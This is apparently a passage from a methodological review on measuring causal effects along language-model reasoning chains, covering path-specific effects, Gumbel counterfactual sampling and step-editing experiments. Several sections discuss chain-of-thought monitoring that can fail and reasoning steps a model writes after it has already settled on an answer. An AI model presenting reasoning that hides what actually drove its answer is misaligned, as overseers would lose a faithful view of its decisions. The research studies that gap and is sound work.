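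*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the twin effects would mislead someone who wants the natural ones. The two coincide if the average outcome is linear in S1 and S2 with no interaction between them. They can also coincide despite an interaction if all the equations are linear and the treatment shifts S1 by the same amount in every individual. Otherwise, the gap depends partly on the correlation between S1(h0) and S1(h1), which experiments cannot reveal. The two-step example has a strong interaction, since its answer equals S1 + S2 − 2·S1·S2.

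Le and colleagues then simulated 320 combinations of parameters in each of several scenarios. In the four with a continuous second mediator, the twins' ranking of the routes differed from that of the natural effects in 37.5% to 59.7% of cases. The twins had the wrong sign in 8.1% to 27.5% of cases for the route through the first mediator alone, and in 18.4% to 36.7% for the route through both. Rankings disagreed more often when the correlation between the two versions of the first mediator was more negative. The fifth term predicted neither kind of error, so it cannot serve as a warning. Some of the errors were small. When the first mediator and outcome were both yes-or-no variables, twins with the wrong sign usually differed from the natural effects by less than 0.05.

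A researcher can partly check the twin effects by comparing their sum with the combined natural effect of both routes through S1, which experiments identify. In the two-step example, the combined effect is 0 and the twin effects sum to −0.18, so the errors on the two routes must total at least 0.18. They actually total at least 0.42, so passing this check would not show that the twins are accurate.

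Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, also use independent draws, but think of each arrow as passing information. They send the changed prompt along one route, and give the variables on that route fresh noise. Everything off the route keeps its ordinary value. For H → S1 → Y, when the real prompt has no hint, the probability that the answer is 1 becomes

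Σ P(Y = 1 | s1′, s2) · P(s1′ | h1) · P(s2 | s1) · P(s1 | h0)

where s1 is the ordinary first step, s1′ is the new one, and the sum covers all three steps. This formula works even though S1 is a recanting witness. In the two-step example, it gives 0.5, compared with 0 in an ordinary run. But sending the *unhinted* prompt along the route also gives 0.5, because the fresh noise alone makes the steps disagree. The effect is 0.5 if one compares it with an ordinary run and 0 if one compares it with a fresh draw, so a result needs to say which comparison it uses.

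### Splitting the cause into parts

Separable effects are defined by changing the cause instead of the mediator. In an example from Robins and colleagues, a trial has compared smokers with people who quit, and researchers want to predict how many heart attacks there would be if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Let N be nicotine and O everything else in the smoke. People in the trial had both or neither, so nobody had O without N.

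Suppose nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, the other substances don't affect blood pressure, and nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks. Then the outcome for people with O but not N is

Σₘ E[Y | smoking, M = m] · P(M = m | not smoking)

where M is blood pressure. This is the formula for the natural direct effect's nested counterfactual, but it now describes a treatment that someone could actually receive. It needs no cross-world assumption, and a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could prove it wrong.

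This approach requires that the parts exist and act separately, as the researcher assumes. Suppose smoking also affects an earlier variable L, which influences both blood pressure and the heart. If only nicotine affects L, the formula uses the values of L among people who quit. If only the other substances affect L, the formula uses the values among smokers. If both affect L, the existing trial cannot identify the outcome, though a new trial that set nicotine and the other substances separately could measure it.

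Even that new trial would not measure the natural direct effect when L is a recanting witness, because the effect needs two values of L and a person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes has only one. Similarly, all separable effects are 0 in the two-step example, because the second step has only one first step to copy, however someone splits the hint. A separable effect credits a part of the cause, which is only sometimes the same as crediting a route.

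### When nobody recorded the witness

The identifying formulas for random draws and twins require data on S1. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to estimate the effect along H → S2 → Y when S1 is hidden but two proxies for it, Z and W, are available. The method requires that Z carry no further information about S2 or Y once S1 and the prompt are known, and that W carry no further information about the prompt, Z or S2 once S1 is known.

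One of their methods has three steps:

1. In runs without the hint, find a function f(W, S2) whose average equals the average of Y for every combination of Z and S2.
2. In runs with the hint, find a function g(W) whose average equals the average of f(W, S2) for every value of Z.
3. Average g(W) over the runs without the hint.

The result is E[Y(h0, S1(h0), S2(h1, S1(h0)))], and subtracting E[Y(h0)] from it gives the effect. Both S1(h0) terms are the same first step from the same run, so Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as independent draws.

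The method still assumes cross-world independence, and the proxies must vary enough to capture the differences in S1. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many values as S1, which is hard to satisfy if S1 can be any sentence. The method also does not separate the two routes through S1. It recovers an effect that experiments could already identify if someone had recorded the first step.

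## What becomes estimable when the model can be run and altered

Robins and colleagues explain that a doctor could in principle measure a drug's natural direct effect by withholding the drug, noting how much aspirin the patient takes, and then giving the same patient the drug with that dose of aspirin. But the first treatment usually rules out the second. An experimenter can easily do both with a language model, by having it write a chain without the hint, pasting that chain after the hinted prompt and reading the answer. The second run uses the same weights as the first and is unaffected by it.

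Being able to run and alter the model makes every edge-consistent effect measurable. It also allows experiments that give two later steps different versions of an earlier one, although random sampling makes the results harder to interpret.

### Why nothing hidden links the steps

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) treats the sampler, which picks the tokens, as drawing separate noise at each position. The weights are the same in every run. So nothing outside the text can affect both a step and the answer, provided the analyst knows the entire context.

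The key-value cache is not an exception, even though later tokens depend on internal states in it that never appear in the text. The network computes those states from the text, so the same text produces the same states, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Analysts need to know the entire context, but parts of it may be hidden. A company's hidden instructions can affect several steps at once, and so can reasoning that a provider shows only in summary. Analysts can also create a hidden common cause by replacing steps with labels. If they record only whether S1 argues for option B, they lose its tone, and a confident tone could affect both S2 and the answer. Pasting the full text of the step avoids this.

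Separate noise also settles the dispute over cross-world assumptions in this setting. Those assumptions could fail if something acted like the gene that affects aspirin use only without the drug and recovery only with it. An ordinary sampler has nothing like that gene, because it draws the chain's noise and the answer's noise separately whatever the prompt contains, which anyone with the code can check. In the invented example of the persuasive sentence, the natural direct effect is therefore 0.16, rather than anywhere from −0.08 to 0.22.

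With two steps, there are eight ways to hand out hinted and unhinted prompts. Each is now a real experiment:

1. Choose a prompt for S1 and have the model write the step.
2. Paste S1 after the prompt chosen for S2 and have the model write S2.
3. Paste both steps after the prompt chosen for the answer and record the answer.

Robins and colleagues use the same construction in medicine, where each arrow leaving the treatment needs its own component of the treatment. They doubt that investigators could make sense of many such components, and testing a version with three would take a trial with eight arms. In a prompt, the experimenter only has to include the hint or leave it out. Ten steps give 2,048 settings, and each can be run, though running all of them takes a lot of compute.

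### Four levels of access

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasoning chains include the facts that influence its predictions, such as a patient's sex in a thyroid diagnosis. Its experiments use four levels of access.

The lowest level is a text-only interface, where the experimenter sends a prompt and receives a chain and an answer. This is enough to estimate total effects. Bürger and colleagues estimated each probability from 1,000 sampled chains, with a fact either in the prompt or removed from it. At that sample size, the standard error of the difference between two probabilities is at most 0.022.

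Text alone also gives a lower bound on how often the fact mattered. If the model gives a particular answer with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the runs that gave that answer with the fact would have given a different one without it. This holds however runs with the fact are paired with runs without it. In the persuasive-sentence example, the bound is 0.58/0.76, so at least 76% of the runs that gave the hinted answer would have answered differently without the hint.

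With a text-only interface, an experimenter can't change the chain. They could put a chain in the user's message, but the model would then process it as the user's text. They could fairly compare ordinary runs that happen to share a first step, since there are no hidden common causes, but two runs rarely share a long step word for word.

Prefilling solves this by letting the experimenter write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Bürger and colleagues used it to skip the chain by starting the reply with "The final answer is:". With prefilling, an experimenter can measure controlled direct effects and every edge-consistent effect.

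Some interfaces also reveal token probabilities. Bürger and colleagues could then read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling many answers. An experimenter can also reuse old runs, estimating E[Y(h1, S(h0))] from chains written with the hint by weighting each chain by P(chain | h0)/P(chain | h1). This works poorly for long chains. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely without the hint, the chain gets a weight of about 130, and a few such chains can dominate the average.

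Someone who can see the probability of every token can run their own sampler and choose its random numbers. A list of the top few tokens is not enough for this.

The highest level is access to the weights, which lets the experimenter read and replace the model's internal states. Bürger and colleagues needed this access to add a fact to the prompt while keeping the states of the existing chain fixed.

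### Two versions of the same step

Copies of the prompt cannot separate H → S1 → Y from H → S1 → S2 → Y, because both routes begin with the same arrow. To separate them, the experimenter must hand out copies of S1 as well. For the route H → S1 → Y:

1. Have the model write one version of the first step without the hint, s1, and another with it, s1′.
2. Paste s1 after the unhinted prompt and have the model write s2.
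3. Paste s1′ and then s2 after the unhinted prompt, and record the answer.

The second step now responds to the unhinted version of S1, and the answer responds to the hinted version. All this takes is prefilling.

The recanting witness theorem still holds, because the procedure doesn't determine which s1′ belongs with which s1. When the model samples, each prompt can lead to many first steps. Pairing s1 and s1′ at random amounts to using recanting twins. In the earlier example this would give 0.5, one value in the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

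An experimenter with the weights can also perform the edge intervention inside the network. They save the keys and values at S1's positions from a hinted run and an unhinted run, then supply the unhinted set while the model generates S2 and the hinted set while it generates the answer. If the two versions of S1 differ in length, the cached states have to move to new positions. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, moved cached blocks of instructions by adjusting the keys' position encoding. Across twelve models, the next-token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those from full recomputation.

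Swapping the cached states of S1 leaves those of s2 unchanged, but pasting s1′ in front of s2 changes them, so the two methods can give different results.

### Words or internal states

Influence "through step 1" can mean influence through its words or through the states at its positions, which depend on the prompt as well as the words. If a model writes "Let me check each option" both with and without the hint, none of the hint's influence passes through the words, but much of it might pass through the states.

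Li's experiments show how much such states can contain. One prompt gave a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status was "pending", followed by the order's status. Li changed the status to "shipped" and updated its cached states, but not the later ones. Llama-3.1-8B still decided as if the order were pending. Recomputing all the later states fully corrected the decision, so the network must have stored the consequence of the old status in the states of later words. Li puts the contribution of the status's own states at less than 1%, but in Mistral-7B, updating them recovered about 14% of the change.

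In another test, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule so that the correct decision reversed. Moving only the states of the later words from one run to the other reversed the decision in all three models tested. Moving the states of the changed word itself had almost no effect.

These were words in a prompt, and the result changed when an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in text before deciding. Updating the status alone was then enough, because the model reread it while reasoning. Hidden states may therefore not matter as much in a long chain as in an immediate decision.

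Still, different internal states can produce the same output. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes an edit to a model's internal state just before the model wrote a number. The edit left the first digit the same but changed the cached states at the preceding position. Swapping cached states between edited and unedited runs changed how strongly the model favoured one continuation over another.

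For someone who monitors the text, the words are the natural mediator. Any influence the hint has through the states at S1's positions then counts as direct, or as part of H → S2 if it affects the second step. Pasting text measures effects defined this way, because the network recomputes the states from whichever prompt the experimenter supplies. Treating the states as the mediator requires access to the weights and an extra variable in the graph, with arrows from both H and S1.

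### How the random draws correspond

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one chain. There is one s1 and one s1′, so there is no pairing problem and an experimenter can compute any nested counterfactual. Even in a long chain, measuring the effect along one route only requires running the model normally, then generating a new version of each step on the route and a new answer.

These effects describe the model under greedy decoding and may not carry over to the sampled runs people usually see. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models produce worse output when forced to pick tokens deterministically. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small influences, since a slight shift in probabilities may change the most probable token and, with it, the rest of the chain.

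When the model samples, a nested counterfactual that involves two versions of a step depends on the coupling between runs (how their random draws are related), which the next-token probabilities do not determine. Suppose that, at one position, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 without the hint, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with it. How often the hint would change the token depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

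Inverse-transform sampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number u. Without the hint, A runs from 0 to 0.4, B from 0.4 to 0.7 and C from 0.7 to 1. With the hint, A runs from 0 to 0.2, B from 0.2 to 0.5 and C from 0.5 to 1. If both runs use the same u, they pick the same token when u is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.5, or above 0.7, so they pick different tokens with probability 0.4.

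Gumbel-max sampling instead adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the largest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that two runs with the same Gumbel noise both pick token j with probability

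1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. For A, this is 1/(1 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 0.20. For B it is 0.25 and for C it is 0.30. The runs agree with probability 0.75, so the token differs with probability 0.25.

| Coupling | Probability that the token differs |
|---|---|
| As much agreement as possible | 0.20 |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.25 |
| Shared u, tokens listed as A, B, C | 0.40 |
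| Shared u, tokens listed as A, C, B | 0.20 |
| Independent draws | 0.68 |
| As little agreement as possible | 1.00 |

The rows do not differ in their probabilities, either with the hint or without it, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish them. The two results for a shared u also show why Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, object to inverse-transform sampling for this purpose. Its counterfactuals depend on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary.

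With Gumbel noise, the experimenter draws the random numbers first, and each prompt's token then follows from those numbers and that prompt's own probabilities. One set of noise therefore determines what the model would write after every possible prompt, as a structural causal model requires. Making the tokens agree as often as possible instead requires knowing both prompts' probabilities when drawing the tokens, as Daliri and colleagues explain, so what the model "would have written" with the hint could depend on which other prompt the experimenter compares it with.

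None of this affects the averages in the eight edge-consistent settings, which are the same under any coupling that keeps the noise of different tokens independent within a run. Sharing noise between these settings can still help, because it often makes the difference between them less variable.

### Counterfactual stability

Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max sampling for a property called counterfactual stability. After the sampler has picked one token, changing the probabilities can switch its pick to another only if the other token's probability grew by a larger factor than the first token's. In their example, A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If A rises to 0.7 and B falls to 0.3, the sampler must pick A again.

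Inverse-transform sampling can replace one token with another even when the second has not become more likely relative to the first. Suppose the probabilities of tokens A, B and C change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. B and C remain equally likely, but any random draw u between 0.6 and 0.7 gives B before the change and C after it.

Stability rules out some couplings but still allows more than one. In the original three-token example, it allows changes from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. If a change from B to C has probability x, the token changes with probability 0.20 + x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.20. Gumbel noise gives x = 0.05.

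Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel noise in particular. They assume that each token has a fixed score, and that the sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score and picks the token with the largest total. Psychologists have used this model of choice since Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927. Under this assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. They justify the assumption by appealing to precedent, which seems suitably cautious. The argument gives researchers a sensible common convention, but it doesn't show that other couplings are mistaken.

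Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and stability is then no longer guaranteed. Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of 2,000 answers from two models, twice per answer, and regenerated the rest. The new text was still closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise, with or without discarding unlikely tokens.

If the first step were a single choice between two tokens, stability would justify the earlier assumption that the hint never turns that step away from option B, and therefore the value of 0.3. Real steps are longer, and once one token differs, the probabilities of all later tokens can differ too. If each token has a 2% chance of differing when all earlier tokens match, a 100-token step stays the same in only 13% of runs.

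Differences in length cause another problem. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at every position, because restarting from the same seed misaligns the noise when the inputs have different lengths. Even with saved states, if a new first step is one token longer than the old one, each later token is sampled with the noise that the original run used for the token after it. The two runs can then diverge as though their noise were independent.

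Chatzi and colleagues used saved noise to compare total and direct effects for individual records. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census entries for 114 people with nonzero incomes, listing sex before occupation and income. To estimate the total effect of sex on income, they changed the person's sex and regenerated everything after it. For the direct effect, they kept the original entries between sex and income and regenerated from income onward, which corresponds to a natural direct effect with the words as mediator. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect did. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing medians would have hidden the effect.

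### Recovering the noise behind a text

Often nobody saved the random numbers behind a chain. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise that could have produced it. For each token in the text:

1. Draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. For every other token in the vocabulary, draw its log probability plus Gumbel noise, restricted to totals below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

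Running the model with this noise reproduces the text if the prompt is unchanged and gives a counterfactual version if the prompt is changed. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method yields a range of counterfactual texts, each with a probability.

Researchers can also change the model itself. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated continuations of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences with the same sampling noise that had produced the originals. Some continuations changed even though they had nothing to do with the Louvre.

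*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses recovered noise for a different purpose, to generate improved versions of student essays. The method finds noise that would have led a language model to write a given essay, then replays that noise with a prompt asking for a better one. A strength setting controls how closely the new version follows the original. This is a useful way to produce similar texts, but it does not estimate what a model would have written, because no sampler produced the original essay. The simplified recovery step also excludes some noise that could have produced the text, and changing the strength changes the weight of noise relative to probability.

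### Whether one particular chain was influenced

Bürger and colleagues argue against labeling individual chains by replaying a run with its recovered noise, leaving out a fact such as a hint, and counting that fact as an influence if the answer changes. They argue that this fails even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed, because removing a fact can shift token probabilities slightly even if the model treats the fact as irrelevant. If a token changes as a result, the chains diverge, and the answer may flip for reasons that have little to do with the fact. Two runs with different seeds could also produce identical chains with the fact present but different answers without it, so identical chains would get opposite labels.

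The second objection is weaker than the first. Identical chains can come from different noise, but averaging over the recovered noise gives both the same probability that the answer would have changed. That probability is well defined once the researcher has chosen a coupling, but it includes flips that any small change to the prompt might have caused. The effects of small changes can vary widely. In a story from Chatzi and colleagues, deleting the word "trusty" from the first sentence altered only the last few words, while renaming the ship changed the ending. Removing an irrelevant sentence from the prompt would therefore be a useful comparison for removing a hint.

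### The order of switching

When experimenters switch the copies of the prompt one at a time, the credit for each arrow depends on the order. Robins and colleagues write out both orders for a treatment with one mediator. In the persuasive-sentence example, if the answer receives the hinted prompt first, the direct arrow gets a credit of 0.16 and the chain gets 0.42. If the chain receives it first, the chain gets 0.24 and the direct arrow gets 0.34. The 0.18 that belongs to neither arrow alone goes to the one whose copy of the prompt is switched second.

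Shapley averaging removes the dependence on order by crediting each arrow with its average contribution over all possible orders. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Here the direct arrow gets 0.25 and the chain gets 0.33.

With ten steps, there are 11 arrows and about 40 million orders, but only 2,048 settings to run. Experimenters can also average over a random sample of orders, each of which requires running 12 settings. The shares always add up to the total effect, and an arrow that makes no difference in any setting has a share of zero.

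Weighting the orders equally is a convention. If a hint works only when the model both sees it while answering and repeats it in the chain, this convention gives each arrow half the credit, although neither would have any effect alone. The shares also belong to the arrows leaving H, so the share of H → S1 includes any effect the changed first step has through S2 and does not separate the routes that pass through S1.

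### What can be estimated at each level

"Separate noise" in the table means that the sampler draws independent random numbers for each step and for the answer. All the rows assume that the experimenter controls the full context.

| Effect | Lowest access needed | Added assumption or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the hint | Text only | None |
| Smallest share of hinted answers that the hint changed | Text only | None |
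| Controlled direct effect with a pasted chain | Prefilling | None |
| Natural direct and indirect effects through the chain's words | Prefilling | Separate noise |
| Other edge-consistent effects | Prefilling | Separate noise |
| Shapley share of each arrow leaving the hint | Prefilling | Separate noise, and equal weight for every order |
| Effect along any single route under greedy decoding | Prefilling | None, but the result applies only to greedy decoding |
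| Range for a single route through a recanting witness, under sampling | Prefilling | Separate noise |
| Exact value for that route, under sampling | Prefilling and the probability of every token | A coupling, such as shared Gumbel noise |
| What an existing chain would have been under another prompt | Prefilling and the probability of every token | A coupling, and noise recovered from the text if nobody saved it |
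| Effect through the internal states at a step's positions | Weights | A choice of which states count as the step, and a coupling if a sampled step needs two versions |

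## Experiments that edit or delete steps in the text

With prefilling, an experimenter can change a step, delete it or end the chain early, then see whether the answer changes. Most experiments on single steps work this way. Which effect they measure depends on what happens to the text after the step.

Suppose a chain contains the steps "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 10 = 14", and the experimenter changes the first to "4 × 6 = 26". If the model rewrites the rest, it may write "26 − 10 = 16" and answer 16. If the experimenter keeps the original second step, the model can copy 14 from it. If the experimenter removes the second step and asks for the answer immediately, the model has to subtract without writing anything down.

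In the table, s1 is the original step, s1′ is the edited one, s2 is the original later text and ∅ means no text. Y is 1 if the model gives its original answer.

| Later text | Comparison | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by the model | E[Y(s1′)] − E[Y(s1)] | Total effect |
| Kept as it was | E[Y(s1′, s2)] − E[Y(s1, s2)] | Controlled direct effect |
| Removed | E[Y(s1′, ∅)] − E[Y(s1, ∅)] | Controlled direct effect with the later text held at nothing |

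All three are effects of a step under a fixed prompt, so none shows how much of a hint's influence passes through it.

### Letting the model rewrite the rest

Much of the later work follows the pattern set by *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning chains averaged four sentences. In one experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. Averaged over the position of the mistake, the answer changed in roughly half of runs on AQuA (algebra problems) but in about 7% on ARC Easy (grade-school science questions).

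These figures compare the answer from each edited run with the original answer. Sampling can also change the answer by chance, so isolating the mistake's effect requires a second set of runs in which the model rewrites the chain from the same point without the mistake.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, changed one random number by up to 3 in each chain for grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Of the chains that had led GPT-4 to the right answer, 68% still did so after the change, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 recovered 65% of the time even on problems it got wrong without a chain, so it wasn't simply giving an answer it could produce without one. It may have treated the wrong number as a typo.

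Jia and Mu (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They took chains that had reached correct answers, altered one step at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks). GPT-4 had followed Gao's errors far more often on GSM8K, in 32% of runs. One possible reason is that Gao sometimes changed a number just before the answer, where the model had little chance to correct the error.

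At first, Jia and Mu changed numbers only on GSM8K and used verbal errors, such as a false analogy, on the other two. They then ran the missing combinations. Verbal errors on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of runs, while changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the type of error. But the type of error mattered a great deal in the BBH arithmetic task, where verbal errors led to wrong answers in at most 24.2% of runs.

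The BBH figure may also be too high. An automatic rule counted one group of BBH runs as following the edit, but two human annotators judged that the model had ignored the edit in 40% of them. How the model recovers is even harder to measure. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify recoveries as silent or explicit corrections, and the share classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to that second model.

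When a model recovers, the experiment shows that the edited step had no total effect on the answer in that run. Their conclusion that the written chain did not determine the answer goes too far, because the model may recover by writing a correction, and its answer may then depend on that correction.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared five kinds of change in 13 models, using 100 GSM8K problems for each. They gave the model the start of a worked solution and had it finish:

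- A wrong equation cost small models 50–60% of their accuracy, but larger models much less.
- A change of units, such as from minutes to seconds, cost even mid-sized models more than 5%, although the arithmetic remained valid.
- A false equation attributed to the problem's author cost small models about 10%.
- Skipped steps also cost small models about 10%.
- Irrelevant extra steps cost between 0 and 6%, even in the smallest models.

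The worked solutions came from the dataset, so these figures describe how a model continues somebody else's reasoning. They also mix two effects. The experimenters asked for the answer immediately after skipping steps, which measures the effect of removing text rather than of an error that the model could correct later.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied nine open-weight models trained to write long chains. They used seven kinds of edit at five points in each model's own chains, on problems that every model had solved. After each edit, the model wrote eight continuations. Most models nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight, even after a false mathematical statement or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

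Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, even though it preserved the meaning. The comparison is uneven, because the paraphrase replaced the whole chain up to that point, while the other edits changed only the latest step. The result still shows that a step's wording can affect the answer separately from its content.

An edit can also have a large effect on the chain and almost none on the answer. Wikipedia text made QwQ-32B's chains 167% longer on average, while paraphrasing made them 44% shorter. An experimenter who recorded only the answer would miss most of these effects.

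The total effect of a step also depends on which model writes the rest of the chain. When von Recum and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue QwQ-32B's edited chains, the smaller model recovered on 67% of problems. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when it continued the smaller model's edited chains.

### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues also cut chains after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. They summarised the results as the area over a curve, which is roughly the share of answers that differed from the full-chain answer, averaged over the cutting points.

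| Questions | Cut chain | Added mistake | Accuracy gained from the chain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The chain changed many answers on LogiQA but barely improved accuracy, so a chain can have a large effect on answers without making them much more accurate. Cutting a chain short measures the joint effect of all the text after the cut. If the model already gives its final answer when the chain is cut after three of five sentences, it didn't need the last two to reach that answer, but the result doesn't show how much each of the first three contributed.

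Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the model's internal states to choose where to cut. At the end of each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from these states and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the estimated probability barely changed during the step. They call these steps confabulated and interpret most of them as text written after the model had already settled on an answer.

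To test this reading, they took 2,088 chains with only this kind of mismatch, cut each at a confabulated step and had the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The second comparison varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Chains | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
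| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
| BBH logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| BBH tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 161 | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The last three differences are compatible with zero. The positive differences are weaker evidence than they look, because Li and colleagues cut each chain at the confabulated step where the estimated probability of the correct answer was highest. A cut there should do better than a random cut, which often comes before the model has worked out the answer. The result shows that the internal estimate helps locate a good stopping point. Showing that the rest of the chain contributes nothing would require comparing the cut chain with the full one.

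Li and colleagues also cut chains at steps where the estimated probability jumped. They expected these cuts to lower accuracy, but it was 4.6 points higher than after nearby cuts. In 73 chains that could be cut both before and after the jump, cutting before it gave no significant advantage over nearby cuts, while cutting after it gave a 13.7-point advantage. They take this as evidence that the text after the jump is redundant. The result would also fit the view that the step with the jump supplied something the model needed.

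Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine cutting with editing. Their True-Thinking Score measures how much a step changes the model's confidence in its final answer y* when the experimenter asks for an answer immediately after the step. C is the text before step s, and a prime marks an altered version:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

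The researchers alter a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3, or by deleting it if it has no numbers. They alter the context by shifting the numbers in all the earlier steps.

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is intact. It can be close to zero for a correct check of an earlier calculation, because the earlier calculation is enough on its own. The second difference shows whether the step can lead the model to y* when the earlier numbers are wrong. A check scores high on this second difference if the model uses it, and low on both if the model ignores it. Because the differences are absolute values, a step that lowers confidence in y* also counts as influential.

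Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Scores were very uneven. On AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's steps had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

These shares probably overstate how many steps have no total effect. Early in a hard problem, the model may give y* a probability near zero with or without the step, because it hasn't done the rest of the reasoning. A step that defines a variable or chooses a method can then score close to zero, even if changing it would substantially alter the later steps. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average, and the low-scoring steps included some that set up notation. "Decorative" therefore means that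 the step has little influence on the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point.

### Keeping the later text

If the later text stays in place, an experimenter can measure each step's effect on every later step without generating new text, because the model only has to compute the probability of each existing token.

Editing one number at a time can miss how a model uses repeated values. If the same value appears in three places and the model goes with the most common one, changing any single copy makes little difference. Gao therefore blanked out numbers in different combinations and used Shapley averaging to divide the credit for each later number among the numbers before it. In one example, the credit was more spread out in more capable models. The computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of values, and text full of blanks is unlike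 anything the model would normally write.

AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues use for local attribution, is cheaper. For each unit t of the output, let L_t be the average log probability of its tokens. The method assumes that

L_t = γ_t + Σₛ α_{s,t} · I(x_s) + Σ_τ β_{τ,t} · I(y_τ) + u_t

where x_s is a unit of the question, y_τ is an earlier unit of the output, and I is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is deleted. The constant is γ_t and the error is u_t. Each α or β is the credit that an earlier unit receives for unit t.

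The default procedure, leave-one-out, deletes one unit per run. Each run gives the effects on all later units, so a chain of 100 units needs about 100 runs.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They deleted the units with the most credit, up to 20% of those before the target, and measured how far the target's log probability fell. The closest competing method was an existing one that masks one sentence at a time and measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, it scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of that method. Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse.

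The credit given to the question started high, fell, and usually peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through the chain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model was returning to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this.

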